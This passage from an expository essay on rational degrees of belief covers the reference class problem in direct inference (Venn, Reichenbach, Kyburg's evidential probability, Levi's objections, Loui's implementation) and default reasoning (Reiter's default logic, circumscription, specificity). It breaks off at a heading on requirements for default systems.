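# Reference Classes and Default Rules as Requirements on Rational Degrees of Belief

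## From general knowledge to a belief about one case

People know much more about kinds of things than about particular ones. A doctor may know how often patients with jaundice have hepatitis without knowing whether a particular jaundiced patient has it. How should general knowledge determine what to believe about a particular case? Philosophers of probability have worked on this question since the nineteenth century, starting from statistics. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up in the 1970s, starting from rules with exceptions, such as "birds typically fly", because they wanted programs that could reach sensible conclusions from incomplete information. The two groups want much the same things from a theory, though they use different terms, and several authors have tried to cover both approaches with one account of probability.

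### Eric and the 80%

In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996) ask what a doctor should believe about a patient named Eric. The doctor knows that Eric has jaundice, that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, that all patients with hepatitis have jaundice, and that patients with hepatitis typically have a fever. These statements make up the doctor's *knowledge base*, the set of statements that expresses everything an agent knows. They don't settle whether Eric has hepatitis. But the doctor has to choose a treatment, and how well it works will almost certainly depend on the disease, so the doctor needs some measure of how likely hepatitis is.

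That measure is a *degree of belief*, a number or an interval from 0 to 1 for how strongly an agent believes a statement about a particular case. The 80% is a *statistical statement*, which gives the proportion of a class that has some property and is true or false whatever anybody believes. Counting the jaundiced patients who have hepatitis would settle whether it is true, but no count could show in the same way that 0.8 was the wrong degree of belief to have about Eric, who either has hepatitis or does not. Bacchus and colleagues explain the difference using possible worlds, the complete ways that things might be. A statistical statement is true or false in each world, depending on how many of the jaundiced patients there have hepatitis, while a degree of belief has meaning only relative to a probability distribution over all the worlds.

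So two doctors can reasonably have different degrees of belief about Eric if only one of them has seen a blood test. But if one puts the proportion at 80% and the other at 30%, at least one of them is wrong. *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'* (Fetzer, 1977) quotes a passage in which the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach makes the same distinction. Reichenbach wrote that the death rate among men aged 21 concerns events in nature and stays the same when we learn that the rate is higher among those with tuberculosis. The probability that a particular man of 21 will die, however, depends on what we know about him.

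Going from the 80% to a degree of belief of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis is *direct inference*, and the class whose statistics the doctor uses, here patients with jaundice, is the *reference class*. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* lists insurance pricing, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis among the places where people reason this way all the time. The mathematics of probability does not require this step. Bacchus and colleagues observe that the only necessary connection between proportions and degrees of belief is that both obey the axioms of probability. A doctor could accept the 80% and still have a degree of belief of 0.1 that Eric has hepatitis without violating any of the axioms.

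Direct inference therefore needs a principle of its own. Thorn's version is roughly that if an agent is justified in believing that a proportion *u* of the class *R* has the property *T*, and that the individual *c* belongs to *R*, then the agent has a defeasible reason to believe that the probability that *c* has *T* is *u*. The reason is defeasible because other things the agent knows can override it, but it is difficult to say which things.

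### Too many classes

In *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn (1866) supposes that eight out of ten men aged fifty will live ten years more, and asks what follows about John Smith, who is fifty. He then starts from John Smith and asks which statistics are appropriate for him. Smith is a man, has consumption (tuberculosis), and comes from a northern climate. Each of these properties puts him in a class, and since every individual has an indefinite number of properties, every individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn writes that it is "altogether arbitrary" under which of these aspects we view the man. The problem of choosing among these classes is called the reference class problem.

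The reference class problem does not arise in ordinary logic. Venn imagines a consumptive pauper of thirty and asks whether the man will live another twenty years. If no consumptive lives to forty, or no pauper lives to fifty, he will not. Either premise, if true, answers the question for certain, and two true premises of this kind can never contradict each other. But suppose, using figures Venn made up, that 99 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, along with 19 in 20 paupers of that age and only one in three consumptives. All three figures can be true together, yet each suggests a different expectation about the same man.

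Venn thought the perplexity came in a mild form and an aggravated one. In the mild form, the classes lie one inside another, as men lie inside the class of animals. Here he took the narrower class, because over many such judgments we will be right more often, and less badly wrong when we are wrong. Smith may also be a farmer from Suffolk, and Venn thought statistics for such narrower classes would be better if we could get enough of them. Since we cannot, we drop one attribute after another until we reach a class large enough to give a dependable average. He called this a practical reason for using a broader class, not a theoretical one. Some attributes, such as consumption, matter too much to drop. An insurer who accepts a consumptive client at all will charge him a much higher premium.

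The problem is worse when neither class contains the other. Suppose nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, and nine out of ten consumptives benefit from it. Should a consumptive Englishman go? Both figures can be true. Even if nearly all consumptive Englishmen die there, the second figure still holds so long as foreign consumptives do better than nine in ten. Venn reaches no decision from these data alone. Common sense favours the second figure, since the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace does, but Venn counts this as outside information. He adds that an insurance office could stay in business by charging the man at either rate, because each rate is right on average for all the clients it covers. The sensible office would make a separate calculation for consumptive Englishmen.

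Reichenbach turned Venn's practice in the mild case into a rule. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter he published in 1938, he considers a man of forty with tuberculosis and asks whether to use the death rate among men of forty or the death rate among the tubercular. He answers, "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics," which here is the class of tubercular men of forty. A cautious doctor will take an X-ray to narrow the class further.

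He also gave an argument for the rule. If half the members of a class have some property, anyone who bets on the property every time will be right in 50% of cases. Suppose the class is divided into two equal parts, and a quarter of one part and three quarters of the other have the property. Someone who bets against the property in the first part and for it in the second will be right in 75% of cases. Dividing a class can never lower the best attainable score, because a bettor can always ignore the division. This assumes that the bettor knows the proportions in the smaller classes. If the figures for those classes are poor, the bettor may do worse with them than without them, which is why the rule needs the word "reliable".

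When Reichenbach restated the rule in 1949, he spoke of the narrowest class for which "reliable" statistics can be compiled, as Fetzer quotes him. Bacchus and colleagues quote the same sentence with "suitable" in place of "reliable". On either wording, the rule needs a limit on how narrow the class can be, because the narrowest class Eric belongs to contains only Eric. The proportion of hepatitis in that class is either 0 or 1, and the doctor does not know which.

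Reichenbach added a second provision, for irrelevant classes. If we know a man's age and that he has tuberculosis, adding his initials puts him in a narrower class, but there is no reason to look for that class's death rate. A further property *C* is irrelevant to an attribute *A* within a class *K* when the proportion of *A* among the members of *K* that have *C* equals the proportion of *A* in *K* as a whole, and the agent may then ignore *C*.

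Fetzer doubts that narrowing the reference class works if it is carried to the limit. He describes the morning of 12 March 1976, when his car failed to start. It was a red 1970 Audi with 88,358.4 miles on it; he had drunk a cup of coffee half an hour before and was wearing a flannel overshirt. Damp in the distributor may have mattered, and the overshirt presumably did not. But with enough true details, the description fits only that one event. Nobody can learn from a class with one member which details made a difference, since that would take a comparison with cases that lacked them. The objection seems right about a complete description. An agent who follows Reichenbach's rule stops well short of one, with a class for which figures exist, and the drawback is that the answer depends on the agent's state of knowledge. Reichenbach accepted this. He did not think that a single case had a probability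 in the strict sense. He held that the frequency in the class gives a "weight" to a wager about the individual, and that talk of the individual's own probability is a convenient abbreviation.

Reichenbach discussed Venn's aggravated form of the problem briefly. When two classes overlap, he recommended using their common part, which in the insurer's case means a separate calculation for consumptive Englishmen. Thorn reports that Reichenbach advised forming no judgment where no figures exist for the common part.

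### Tweety

The literature on default reasoning has its own stock example, a bird called Tweety. If all they know about Tweety is that she is a bird, most people will conclude that she flies. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), describes the pattern as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...", and says more exactly that an agent draws a certain conclusion if it cannot deduce certain information from the knowledge base. Understood this way, "Birds typically fly" is a *default rule*, a rule that an agent applies unless something known about the case blocks it.

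Reiter shows why ordinary logic cannot easily replace default rules. If we write that all birds fly and that penguins are birds that do not fly, we have a contradiction as soon as there is a penguin. We can avoid the contradiction by writing that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on, but then we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies from knowing only that she is a bird. We would first have to prove that she is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception.

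As Bacchus and colleagues formulate it, the knowledge base has two default rules, that birds typically fly and that penguins typically do not, and one strict fact, that all penguins are birds. When we now learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies. This never happens in ordinary deduction, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when we add another. Logicians call this property monotonicity. In *nonmonotonic reasoning*, new information can lead us to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject.

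Besides taking back the conclusion that Tweety flies, we want to conclude that she does *not* fly. Both rules apply to her, since she is a bird and a penguin. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, discusses the same situation with an emu named Edna. If each rule is a mere default, an agent can build a consistent argument that Edna flies and another that she does not. Poole prefers the second because the rule about emus is more specific. His test, simplified, is to ask which rules would apply if we knew less. If we knew only that Edna was a bird, the rule about birds would apply and the rule about emus would not. If we knew only that she was an emu, both would apply, because every emu is a bird.

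This has the same structure as Venn's mild form. Penguins are a subclass of birds, as consumptive men are a subclass of men, and in both cases we rely on the narrower class. Preferring information about a narrower class to information about a wider class that contains it is called *specificity*. Thorn remarks that it belongs to both traditions, as do Bacchus and colleagues. Venn's aggravated form also has a counterpart in Poole's example of Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically favour a strong defence, and people who favour a strong defence typically are not pacifists. Neither class contains the other, and Poole's method does not favour either answer about whether Dick is a pacifist.

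Direct inference is also nonmonotonic. Suppose Eric's doctor learns that Eric is a child and has good figures showing that only 30% of jaundiced children have hepatitis. The doctor's degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis then drops from 0.8 to 0.3, although the 80% figure is still true. Direct inference does differ from default reasoning in one way. Venn and Reichenbach stopped short of the narrowest class because its statistics were too sparse, but a default rule has no sample size, so their reason for stopping has no obvious counterpart in Tweety's case.

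### A number or a conclusion

Bacchus and colleagues say that intuitions about reference classes and default rules often lead to "identical desiderata": prefer the more specific information, and ignore what is irrelevant. But the two kinds of reasoning produce different kinds of conclusion. The doctor ends with a degree of belief of 0.8, which leaves the decision open because the right treatment also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Reichenbach gives the example of a friend who may arrive by train. If the chance is one in three, we had better go to the station, since leaving a friend waiting is worse than making a wasted trip. If it is one in a hundred, we stay at home. Concluding only that the friend probably will not come fits both situations, so it would be a poor guide in the first.

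Default reasoning gives us a conclusion with no degree of belief attached, such as that Tweety does not fly. We then reason from it as we would from any other fact, until we learn something that makes us withdraw it. Often this is all we need. In Reiter's example, a traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York listed in the timetable assumes that there is none, and plans the day without assigning the flight a probability such as 0.02.

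An obvious way to bring the two together is to read "birds typically fly" as the statistical statement that almost all birds fly. The default rule then gives a proportion close to 1, and Tweety's case becomes direct inference like Eric's. Bacchus and colleagues adopt this reading, but there are two reasons to doubt it. Someone may accept the rule without meaning anything about proportions, and a degree of belief close to 1 is still a number, which is not obviously the same as a conclusion one can act on. Whether one probabilistic method can work for both traditions depends a good deal on whether these doubts can be answered.

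Henry Kyburg approached the problem through statistics, with an elaborate set of rules for finding the right reference class. Designers of default systems drew up their own formal requirements, and Matthew Ginsberg argued that probability belonged in default reasoning. Bacchus, Grove, Halpern and Koller then claimed to meet both sets of requirements with the random-worlds method. It treats every possible world that fits the knowledge base as equally likely, and the degree of belief in a statement is the proportion of those worlds in which it holds. The remaining disputes are largely about the method's results when reference classes conflict, its interpretation of default rules, and how far its answers depend on the language used to express the agent's knowledge.

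## Kyburg's position: probability from the right reference class

Reichenbach's rule is to take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. It leaves the user to judge how good statistics must be to count as reliable, and what to do when two classes merely overlap and we have no figures for their common part. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, spent about forty years trying to replace such judgments with formal rules. He published a first version of his theory in 1961 and a complete one in *The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1974). By his own account, it was hard to be sure in a practical case that one had found the right class in that system, and he reworked the definitions in *The Reference Class* (1983) partly for that reason. Several of his shorter papers are dated 2013 or 2022, when they went online, though he wrote them decades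 earlier.

The idea behind the theory, according to Kyburg and Teng's *Evidential Probability* (2001), is that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world and that the probability of a particular event should depend on everything we know about that event.

### Intervals instead of prior probabilities

*Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013) defines a probability in this theory as an interval within [0, 1] that depends on a statement and a body of knowledge. If Eric's doctor knows only that between 75% and 85% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, the probability that Eric has it is [0.75, 0.85]. The interval has width because the statistics are imprecise, not because the doctor is hesitant. Exact statistics give an interval with no width, such as [0.8, 0.8]. If an agent has no useful information about a statement, the interval is [0, 1].

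Bayesians instead start from a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the possibilities before the evidence comes in. They update it by *conditionalization*, which means that on learning that *e* is true, they replace the probability of each statement with the probability it already had given *e*. The difficulty is where the prior comes from. Kyburg (2013), in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, quotes Frank Ramsey, who wrote that a man's expectation of drawing a white or a black ball may "within the limits of consistency be any he likes". Kyburg did not want to leave agents this freedom. In his theory, two agents with the same body of knowledge have the same interval, and neither needs a prior. Researchers in artificial intelligence had complained for years that we seldom have enough statistics to guide our beliefs, and Kyburg asked how far we can go with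 the statistics we do have.

An agent without a prior can still respect the axioms of probability. According to *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, one can prove that for any finite set of statements and any body of knowledge there is an ordinary probability function whose values all fall inside Kyburg's intervals.

The theory also assigns the same probability to any two statements that the agent knows to be true or false together. Suppose you know that you will choose chocolate ice cream if and only if the next toss of a certain coin lands tails. Then "I will not choose chocolate" has the same probability as "the coin lands heads". Nobody has statistics about this one choice, but there are plenty about coin tosses. Kyburg relies on this condition to argue that some statistics always bear on a statement, however unusual its subject. However, the agent must then consider the classes for every equivalent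 statement, so there are many more classes to choose from.

### The procedure

Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes the first program to apply Kyburg's rules, and his example is the next game of a baseball team, the New York Mets. To find the probability of a statement *t*, an agent goes through these steps:

1. Collect the statements of the form "*x* belongs to *Z*" that the agent knows to be equivalent to *t*. If *t* is "I win my bet" and the bet is on the Mets, one of these is "the next game belongs to the class of Mets victories".
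2. For each such *x*, list the classes *Y* that the agent knows *x* belongs to, such as home games, or home games in which Dwight Gooden pitches.
3. For each *Y*, find the narrowest interval that the agent's knowledge supports for the proportion of *Y* that lies in *Z*. Each *Y*, with its interval, is a candidate.
4. Compare the candidates. Two of them conflict when neither interval lies inside the other.
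5. Drop every candidate that conflicts with another, unless one of Kyburg's rules for conflicts gives it precedence over that other one.
6. Among the candidates that remain, take the one with the narrowest interval. That interval is the probability of *t*.

The steps always lead to exactly one answer. Candidates that survive step 5 cannot conflict, since each would need precedence over the other. Their intervals are therefore nested, and one is the narrowest. At least one candidate always survives, because *x* belongs to the class whose only member is *x*. If the agent does not already know the answer, the interval for that class is [0, 1], which contains every other interval and so conflicts with none.

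Suppose the interval for victories is [0.4, 0.8] in home games and [0.1, 0.6] in home games that Gooden pitches and in which Keith Hernandez bats. The intervals overlap but neither contains the other, so they conflict, and the agent uses the more specific class. Now suppose the interval is [0.4, 0.8] for home games and [0.3, 0.7] for games in which Hernandez bats, home or away. These intervals conflict too, but neither class contains the other, so the agent can use neither interval and must fall back on a third class, which often gives a much weaker answer.

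If the agent has no idea how the Mets do at home when Gooden pitches and Hernandez bats, the interval for that class is [0, 1]. The interval for home games in general is [0.3, 0.5]. It lies inside the first, so the two do not conflict, and step 6 gives [0.3, 0.5] even though it comes from the more general class. This is the *strength rule*, under which the agent prefers more precise statistics when they do not conflict with those of a competing class. It replaces Reichenbach's requirement that the statistics be "reliable". The agent does not have to decide whether the figures for a narrow class are good enough, because poor figures yield a wide interval, and the rule selects any narrower interval inside it.

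Bacchus and colleagues illustrate the strength rule with someone who knows that 70% to 80% of birds chirp, but only that at most 99% of magpies do. If this person always used the narrower class, the probability that a particular magpie chirps would be [0, 0.99], which is almost useless. The strength rule gives [0.7, 0.8]. But under this rule, learning more about magpies can abruptly make the person's belief about this one much vaguer. If the person learns that at most 79% of magpies chirp, [0.7, 0.8] no longer lies inside the interval for magpies, so the two conflict and the narrower class takes precedence, giving [0, 0.79].

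### Rules for conflicts

Specificity is the most familiar rule for resolving conflicts between reference classes. Suppose we know that half the balls in a room are black, that 80% of the balls in urn A are black, and that ball 18 is in urn A, which is in the room. The 80% takes precedence because the balls in urn A are a subset of the balls in the room. Kyburg worded the rule more broadly than Reichenbach, because equivalent statements can be about different kinds of things. "The next draw from the room yields a black ball" is about an event, and no set of balls is a subset of a set of draws. On Kyburg's wording, the frequency for urn A still overrides the frequency for draws from the room if we know that this draw belongs to a subset of those draws with the same 80%.

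*Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) justifies specificity by counting models, the possible worlds that fit the agent's premises, much as the random-worlds method does. When the agent adds the premise that an individual belongs to a narrower class, fewer models remain, and the proportion of them in which the individual has the property falls within the narrower class's interval.

Specificity is enough to handle Tweety the penguin, but *Beyond Specificity* (Kyburg, 1989) gives a counterexample where it is not. A room has ten cages. Nine of them hold one sparrow and two penguins each, and the tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins. So 180 of the 200 birds are sparrows, and 90% of the birds in the room fly. Someone picks a cage at random, then picks a bird at random from that cage and calls it Tweety. Should we expect Tweety to fly?

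Nine times in ten the cage is a small one, where two birds in three are penguins. One time in ten it is the big one, where only two in 173 are. So the probability that Tweety does not fly is

0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 2/173 ≈ 0.60.

Tweety is probably a penguin, even though 90% of the birds in the room fly. The 90% figure should therefore be set aside, but specificity doesn't justify doing so. That would require a narrower class of birds in the room that we know Tweety belongs to, and in which about 60% are penguins. We know of no such class, since Tweety may have come from the big cage. In fact, no class of birds in the room has exactly the right proportion. The exact probability that Tweety is a penguin is 104/173, so the class would have to include at least 104 penguins, and the room has only 20.

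Applying specificity to the cage relies on the cage usually being full of penguins, and Kyburg points out that we can change the numbers so that it usually isn't. Suppose four cages hold three penguins each, and the other six hold 60 sparrows and 40 penguins each. Most cages now hold mostly sparrows, and about 59% of all the birds in the room fly. But a bird picked in two steps is a penguin with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

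Kyburg's solution is to count pairs of a cage and a bird. A statement about a bird in the room can be restated as one about pairs, with the same 90%. The pairs in which the bird comes from the chosen cage are a subset of all the pairs, so specificity works for pairs although it failed for birds. We have to read the pairs as outcomes of an experiment, because a list of each bird with its own cage has 200 entries, of which 180 are sparrows, and that gives 90% again. The 0.60 is the frequency of penguins over many draws. In a thousand draws, about 900 come from the small cages and yield about 600 penguins, while the hundred or so from the big cage yield about one.

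Kyburg calls this the Bayesian principle, because the chance of picking each cage acts as a prior probability. But this prior is a frequency that the agent knows, and we could not use the rule without knowing how the cage was chosen. He thought that ordinary default rules have the same structure. Almost all species of mammals bear live young, yet we have no reason to expect a particular mammal to do so, since half of mammals are male. The rule is first about species and then about the females that reproduce within each species, just as the experiment is first about cages and then about the birds in a cage. An egg-laying species such as the platypus corresponds to an unusual cage.

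Kyburg's other rule is to prefer a larger sample to any smaller sample it includes. Suppose that 75% of a sample of 10,000 birds can fly. Almost all samples of that size closely resemble the population they come from, so unless we have reason to think this one is unusual, we can infer that more than 70% of all birds fly. This is also direct inference, with the sample as the individual and all samples of that size as the reference class. Now suppose that only 50% of 5,000 birds within that sample can fly. By the same reasoning, we would infer from this smaller sample that less than 70% of all birds fly. Specificity does not settle which inference to accept, and applying it to the samples themselves would favor the smaller one, because it is a subset of the larger.

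The figures in this example are strange. If 7,500 of the 10,000 birds fly but only 2,500 of the 5,000 do, then all the other 5,000 must fly. No random division would produce that, and anyone who saw it would want to know how the sample was collected. But the rule itself is reasonable. We should not throw away half of our observations and then draw a different conclusion from the rest.

Kyburg tentatively concluded that these rules settle every conflict that can be settled, because he had found no clear example that called for another rule. He even treated specificity as a special case of the rule for compound experiments, since a set of pairs can represent a set of single things. The rules leave some conflicts unsettled, and Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013) admit in *A Modification to Evidential Probability* that these had long been a problem for the system.

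### Which sets count as classes

The procedure breaks down if any set can be a reference class. Bacchus and colleagues describe the class made up of Eric and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. If there are 200 such patients, at most one of the class's 201 members has hepatitis. This conflicts with the 80% figure for jaundiced patients in general. The new class is narrower, so it takes precedence by specificity, and the doctor concludes that Eric almost certainly does not have hepatitis.

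Philosophers call such artificial classes gerrymandered. We can build another one that supports the opposite conclusion by adding Eric to the jaundiced patients who have hepatitis, since nearly all members of that class have the disease. The two classes conflict, neither contains the other, and Eric is their only common member. So if an agent accepts every set as a class, the procedure falls back on the class that contains only Eric, with the interval [0, 1]. We can do the same for any individual and any property, so such an agent could never learn anything from statistics.

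Kyburg therefore restricted the classes that an agent may use, as did John Pollock, another philosopher who based probability on reference classes. Their restrictions differ, but both rule out classes formed with "or", such as "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, or Eric". Bacchus and colleagues object that the restrictions do not remove the problem entirely, as Kyburg himself observed in 1974, and that they can rule out useful information. For example, Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease, appears only in babies from two populations, Jews of east-European extraction and French Canadians from a certain area. In the two populations together, 2% of babies have it. An agent who has only that figure cannot use it for a baby from either population, because the combined class is formed with "or". If the class were allowed, the strength rule would give the right sort of answer. The agent has no separate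 figure for, say, the French Canadian babies, so the interval for them is wide and contains 0.02, and the agent would use the 2%.

This objection seems right about the restriction on "or", but it does not show that no restriction could work. We can tell from a baby's family that it belongs to one of the two populations, without knowing whether it has Tay-Sachs. In the other case, we chose everyone except Eric by whether they had hepatitis, which is what we want to know about him, and added Eric by name. A restriction that captured this difference would keep the 2% and exclude the artificial class. But it would have to be stated formally, and the word "or" is a poor sign of the difference, because someone could coin a single term for either class. Bacchus and colleagues avoid the problem because the random-worlds method does not choose a reference class.

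They also object that Kyburg's procedure considers statements that the agent knows to be equivalent to *t*, but not statements that merely imply *t* or follow from it. Suppose Eric has promised to see a specialist if he has hepatitis, and the doctor is certain that he will keep his word. Then the probability that he sees a specialist should be at least as high as the probability that he has hepatitis, whatever the statistics on visits to specialists. The difficulty is greatest when the agent knows such an implication only about one person. A general implication, such as "all patients with hepatitis have jaundice", limits the proportions in every class, so the agent can use it when working out the intervals.

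### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi agreed with Kyburg that probabilities need not be exact numbers. He represented an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions and required this set to obey *confirmational conditionalization*. If an agent learns *e* and keeps the same standards for judging evidence, the new set must consist of the earlier functions conditioned on *e*. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi (2002) argues that Kyburg's theory violates this requirement, and he attributes the violation to Kyburg's preference for more precise statistics over those of a narrower class.

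In one of Levi's cases, a fair coin decides whether a ball comes from urn A or urn B. Urn A has 90 red balls in 100. Urn B has either 90 or 80 red balls in 100, and Jones has no idea which. Before the toss, the probability of a red ball is half of 0.9 plus half of something between 0.8 and 0.9, which gives [0.85, 0.9]. Then Jones learns that the coin has chosen urn B. The interval for draws from urn B alone is [0.8, 0.9], which contains [0.85, 0.9], so there is no conflict. By the strength rule Jones therefore keeps [0.85, 0.9], even though this interval gives half its weight to urn A, which Jones now knows was not used.

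Both possible versions of urn B contain one white ball, and urn A has none. Before the toss the probability of white is 0.005, and for draws from urn B it is 0.01. These exact figures conflict, so this time Jones has to use the narrower class. Jones therefore uses one class for whether the ball is red and another for whether it is white.

The strength rule seems plainly wrong here. Kyburg treats nested intervals as a sign that two classes agree, but Jones knows more about the classes than their intervals show. The proportion of red balls in the two urns together is the average of 0.9 and the proportion in urn B. Unless urn B has exactly 90 red balls, its proportion must be lower than that average. So Jones knows that the two proportions differ in every case but one, and comparing only the intervals ignores this. Kyburg could meet this objection by narrowing the rule so that it does not apply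 when the agent knows of such a difference.

Levi's other case is harder to repair. Urn C has 90 black balls and 10 white, and urn D has 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a ball at random from one of the urns, and Smith does not know how that person chose the urn. Call the draw a winner if it is a black ball from C or a white ball from D. Whichever urn the person uses, 90% of draws are winners. Smith then learns that the ball is black, so the draw is a winner exactly if it came from C. Smith does not know how often black draws come from C, so the interval for that narrower class is [0, 1]. By the strength rule, the probability of a winner stays at 0.9, so the probability that the urn was C changes from [0, 1] to 0.9.

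Conditionalization does not give this result. If the probability of C was *x* before the draw, then after a black ball it is

0.9*x* / (0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)).

This is 0 when *x* is 0, 0.5 when *x* is 0.1, 0.9 when *x* is 0.5, and 1 when *x* is 1. If *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the result, and the black ball has not narrowed the interval. Someone would get Kyburg's 0.9 by first considering the two urns equally likely, which Smith has no reason to do. If the person always uses urn D, every black draw is a loser. The 0.9 is right for all draws taken together, just as Venn's insurance office could charge a rate that was right on average for all its clients and wrong for many of them.

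Kyburg replied that Levi's requirement is worse. Levi requires an agent to use the narrowest class that the agent knows the case falls under. In their standard example, Petersen is a Swede, and we know that 90% of Swedes are Protestants. In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* (2022), Kyburg grants that if someone draws Petersen at random from the Swedes, the chance that Petersen is a Protestant is 0.9, but objects that applying the principle generally leads to trivial results. We almost always know something more about a person than the class for which we have statistics. If Petersen lives on a certain street, and we have no figures for Swedes on that street, an agent who has to use the narrowest class is left with the interval [0, 1] or must choose a prior.

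In *Normative and Descriptive Ideals*, Kyburg accepted Levi's formal point that updating by conditionalization is inconsistent with Kyburg's own intervals. But he said that, other things being equal, people tend both to conditionalize and to prefer reference classes that give fairly precise probabilities. In a few special situations these tendencies conflict, and so do our intuitions. He did not think that breaking the rule for updating made anyone logically inconsistent, and he hoped that running artificial-intelligence systems on a range of sensible cases would help to decide between the two tendencies.

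Levi did not expect his argument to convince Kyburg, who was already prepared to give up the idea that a rational agent must believe everything that follows from its beliefs. But Levi objected to getting a figure of 0.9 from one black ball and no prior, writing that "there is no free lunch". This seems fair, since anyone who wants an informative answer about the urn has to supply either a prior or, like Kyburg, the assumption that a black draw is typical. That assumption is reasonable in Petersen's case, where we have no particular reason to think that his street matters, but much less reasonable for the urns, where we know that the proportion of winners among black draws depends entirely on how the person chose the urn.

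### What a program can compute

By 1986 Kyburg's colleague Ronald Loui had a working version of the procedure, and he asked how much of the system was needed, how much a computer could handle, and how much was "philosophical fat". Loui found that most of the computing went into finding the classes a case belongs to and working out which classes take precedence over others. Both tasks called for proofs in set theory, while checking whether two intervals conflict only requires comparing numbers.

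Loui used this difference to save work. The program starts with the candidate that has the narrowest interval and compares it only with the rivals it conflicts with. If the candidate takes precedence over a rival, the program drops that rival permanently, since a candidate that loses a conflict can't be the final answer. If there is any rival it doesn't take precedence over, the program moves on to the next candidate. Loui's first version took each class with known statistics and tried to prove that the case belonged to it, then tried to prove which classes contained which, but this required too many proofs. He later preferred to start from the classes that the case was known to belong to and work outwards to larger ones, because each step then finds a new class and also shows that the smaller one takes precedence over it.

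Some parts of the theory mattered less in practice. Loui's program could search through chains of equivalent statements, but he judged this a convenience that users could do without. He also found Kyburg's set-theoretic language far richer than necessary, because it was easier to give a complicated set a simple name and enter its relations to other sets by hand than to have the program derive them from its definition. For applications he proposed a very small language, in which one class counts as a subset of another only if its name shows it, as "home games with Gooden pitching" does for "home games". Users of this language cannot form the class made up of Eric and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis unless they give it its own name, but the same is true of the combined class for Tay-Sachs.

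*Theory and Computation of Uncertain Inference and Decision*, Loui's 1987 dissertation, extended the system and proposed a way to make decisions with its intervals. Loui could not remove the difficulty that any item in the knowledge base may matter to any question. A new statistic about a class that includes the Mets' next game can change the answer to a question about that game, so a program cannot do much of the work in advance. He thought the system suited diagnosis and identification, where mistakes are worse than delays.

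## Default reasoning: what rules with exceptions are expected to do

Kyburg's procedure produces an interval, and someone must still decide how to use it. The logicians who studied default rules wanted a conclusion that a program could use as its next premise. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) starts from a program he had proposed in 1960, which would store most of its knowledge as sentences of logic and choose an action by deducing that it should perform it. Such a program runs into what McCarthy called the qualification problem, the same difficulty that Reiter found with the exceptions to "birds fly". A rowing boat will get you across a river if it has oars, if it doesn't leak, and so on indefinitely. McCarthy wanted the program to jump to the conclusion that the obstacles it knows about are the only ones.

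Using probabilities for this would require somebody to supply them, starting with the probability of a missing oar given everything else the program knows. Bacchus and colleagues think the difficulty of choosing such priors did much to make the Bayesian approach unpopular among researchers working with logic. A rule may also have little to do with frequencies. Lehmann and Magidor (1992) point out in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that people may get their rules from causal knowledge or conventions of speech as well as from statistics. Reiter's traveller, for example, relies on the convention that timetables list every flight.

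### Two ways to write "birds typically fly"

The default logic that Reiter published in 1980 adds a new kind of inference rule to ordinary logic. "Birds typically fly" becomes

Bird(x) : Fly(x) / Fly(x)

which means that if *x* is a bird, and it is consistent with everything the agent believes that *x* flies, the agent may conclude that *x* flies. The agent applies such rules until no more of them apply. Reiter calls the resulting set of beliefs an *extension*.

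We now add the rule Penguin(x) : not Fly(x) / not Fly(x), the fact that all penguins are birds, and the fact that Tweety is a penguin. If the agent applies the bird rule first, it concludes that Tweety flies, and the penguin rule no longer applies because its conclusion would be inconsistent. If it applies the penguin rule first, it concludes that Tweety does not fly, and the bird rule no longer applies. So there are two extensions, and nothing in default logic favors the second.

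Circumscription uses ordinary logic but restricts the worlds that the agent considers. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) writes the rule about birds as "every bird that is not abnormal in aspect 1 flies" and the rule about penguins as "every penguin that is not abnormal in aspect 2 does not fly". The agent considers only the worlds with no more abnormality than the facts require, and concludes whatever is true in all of them. Tweety the penguin must be abnormal in at least one aspect. In some of the remaining worlds she is an abnormal bird that doesn't fly, and in others she is an abnormal penguin that does. The agent therefore reaches no conclusion about whether she flies.

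Both systems can give the right answer if whoever writes the rules also specifies how they interact. In default logic, we can rewrite the rule about birds so that it applies only if it is consistent to assume that *x* flies *and is not a penguin*. In circumscription, we can tell the agent to minimise abnormality among penguins before it minimises abnormality among birds. But then whoever adds a rule about ostriches must also revise the rule about birds or the order of priorities. Bacchus and colleagues consider this impractical for a large knowledge base.

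Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, find a deeper weakness in how these systems translate conditional statements. The statement "if a bird is a penguin, it normally flies" is false, but "normally, a bird either is not a penguin or flies" is true because most birds fly. The natural translations of the two statements into circumscription are logically equivalent, so the system cannot distinguish a claim about penguins from a claim that holds only because penguins are rare.

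### The requirements

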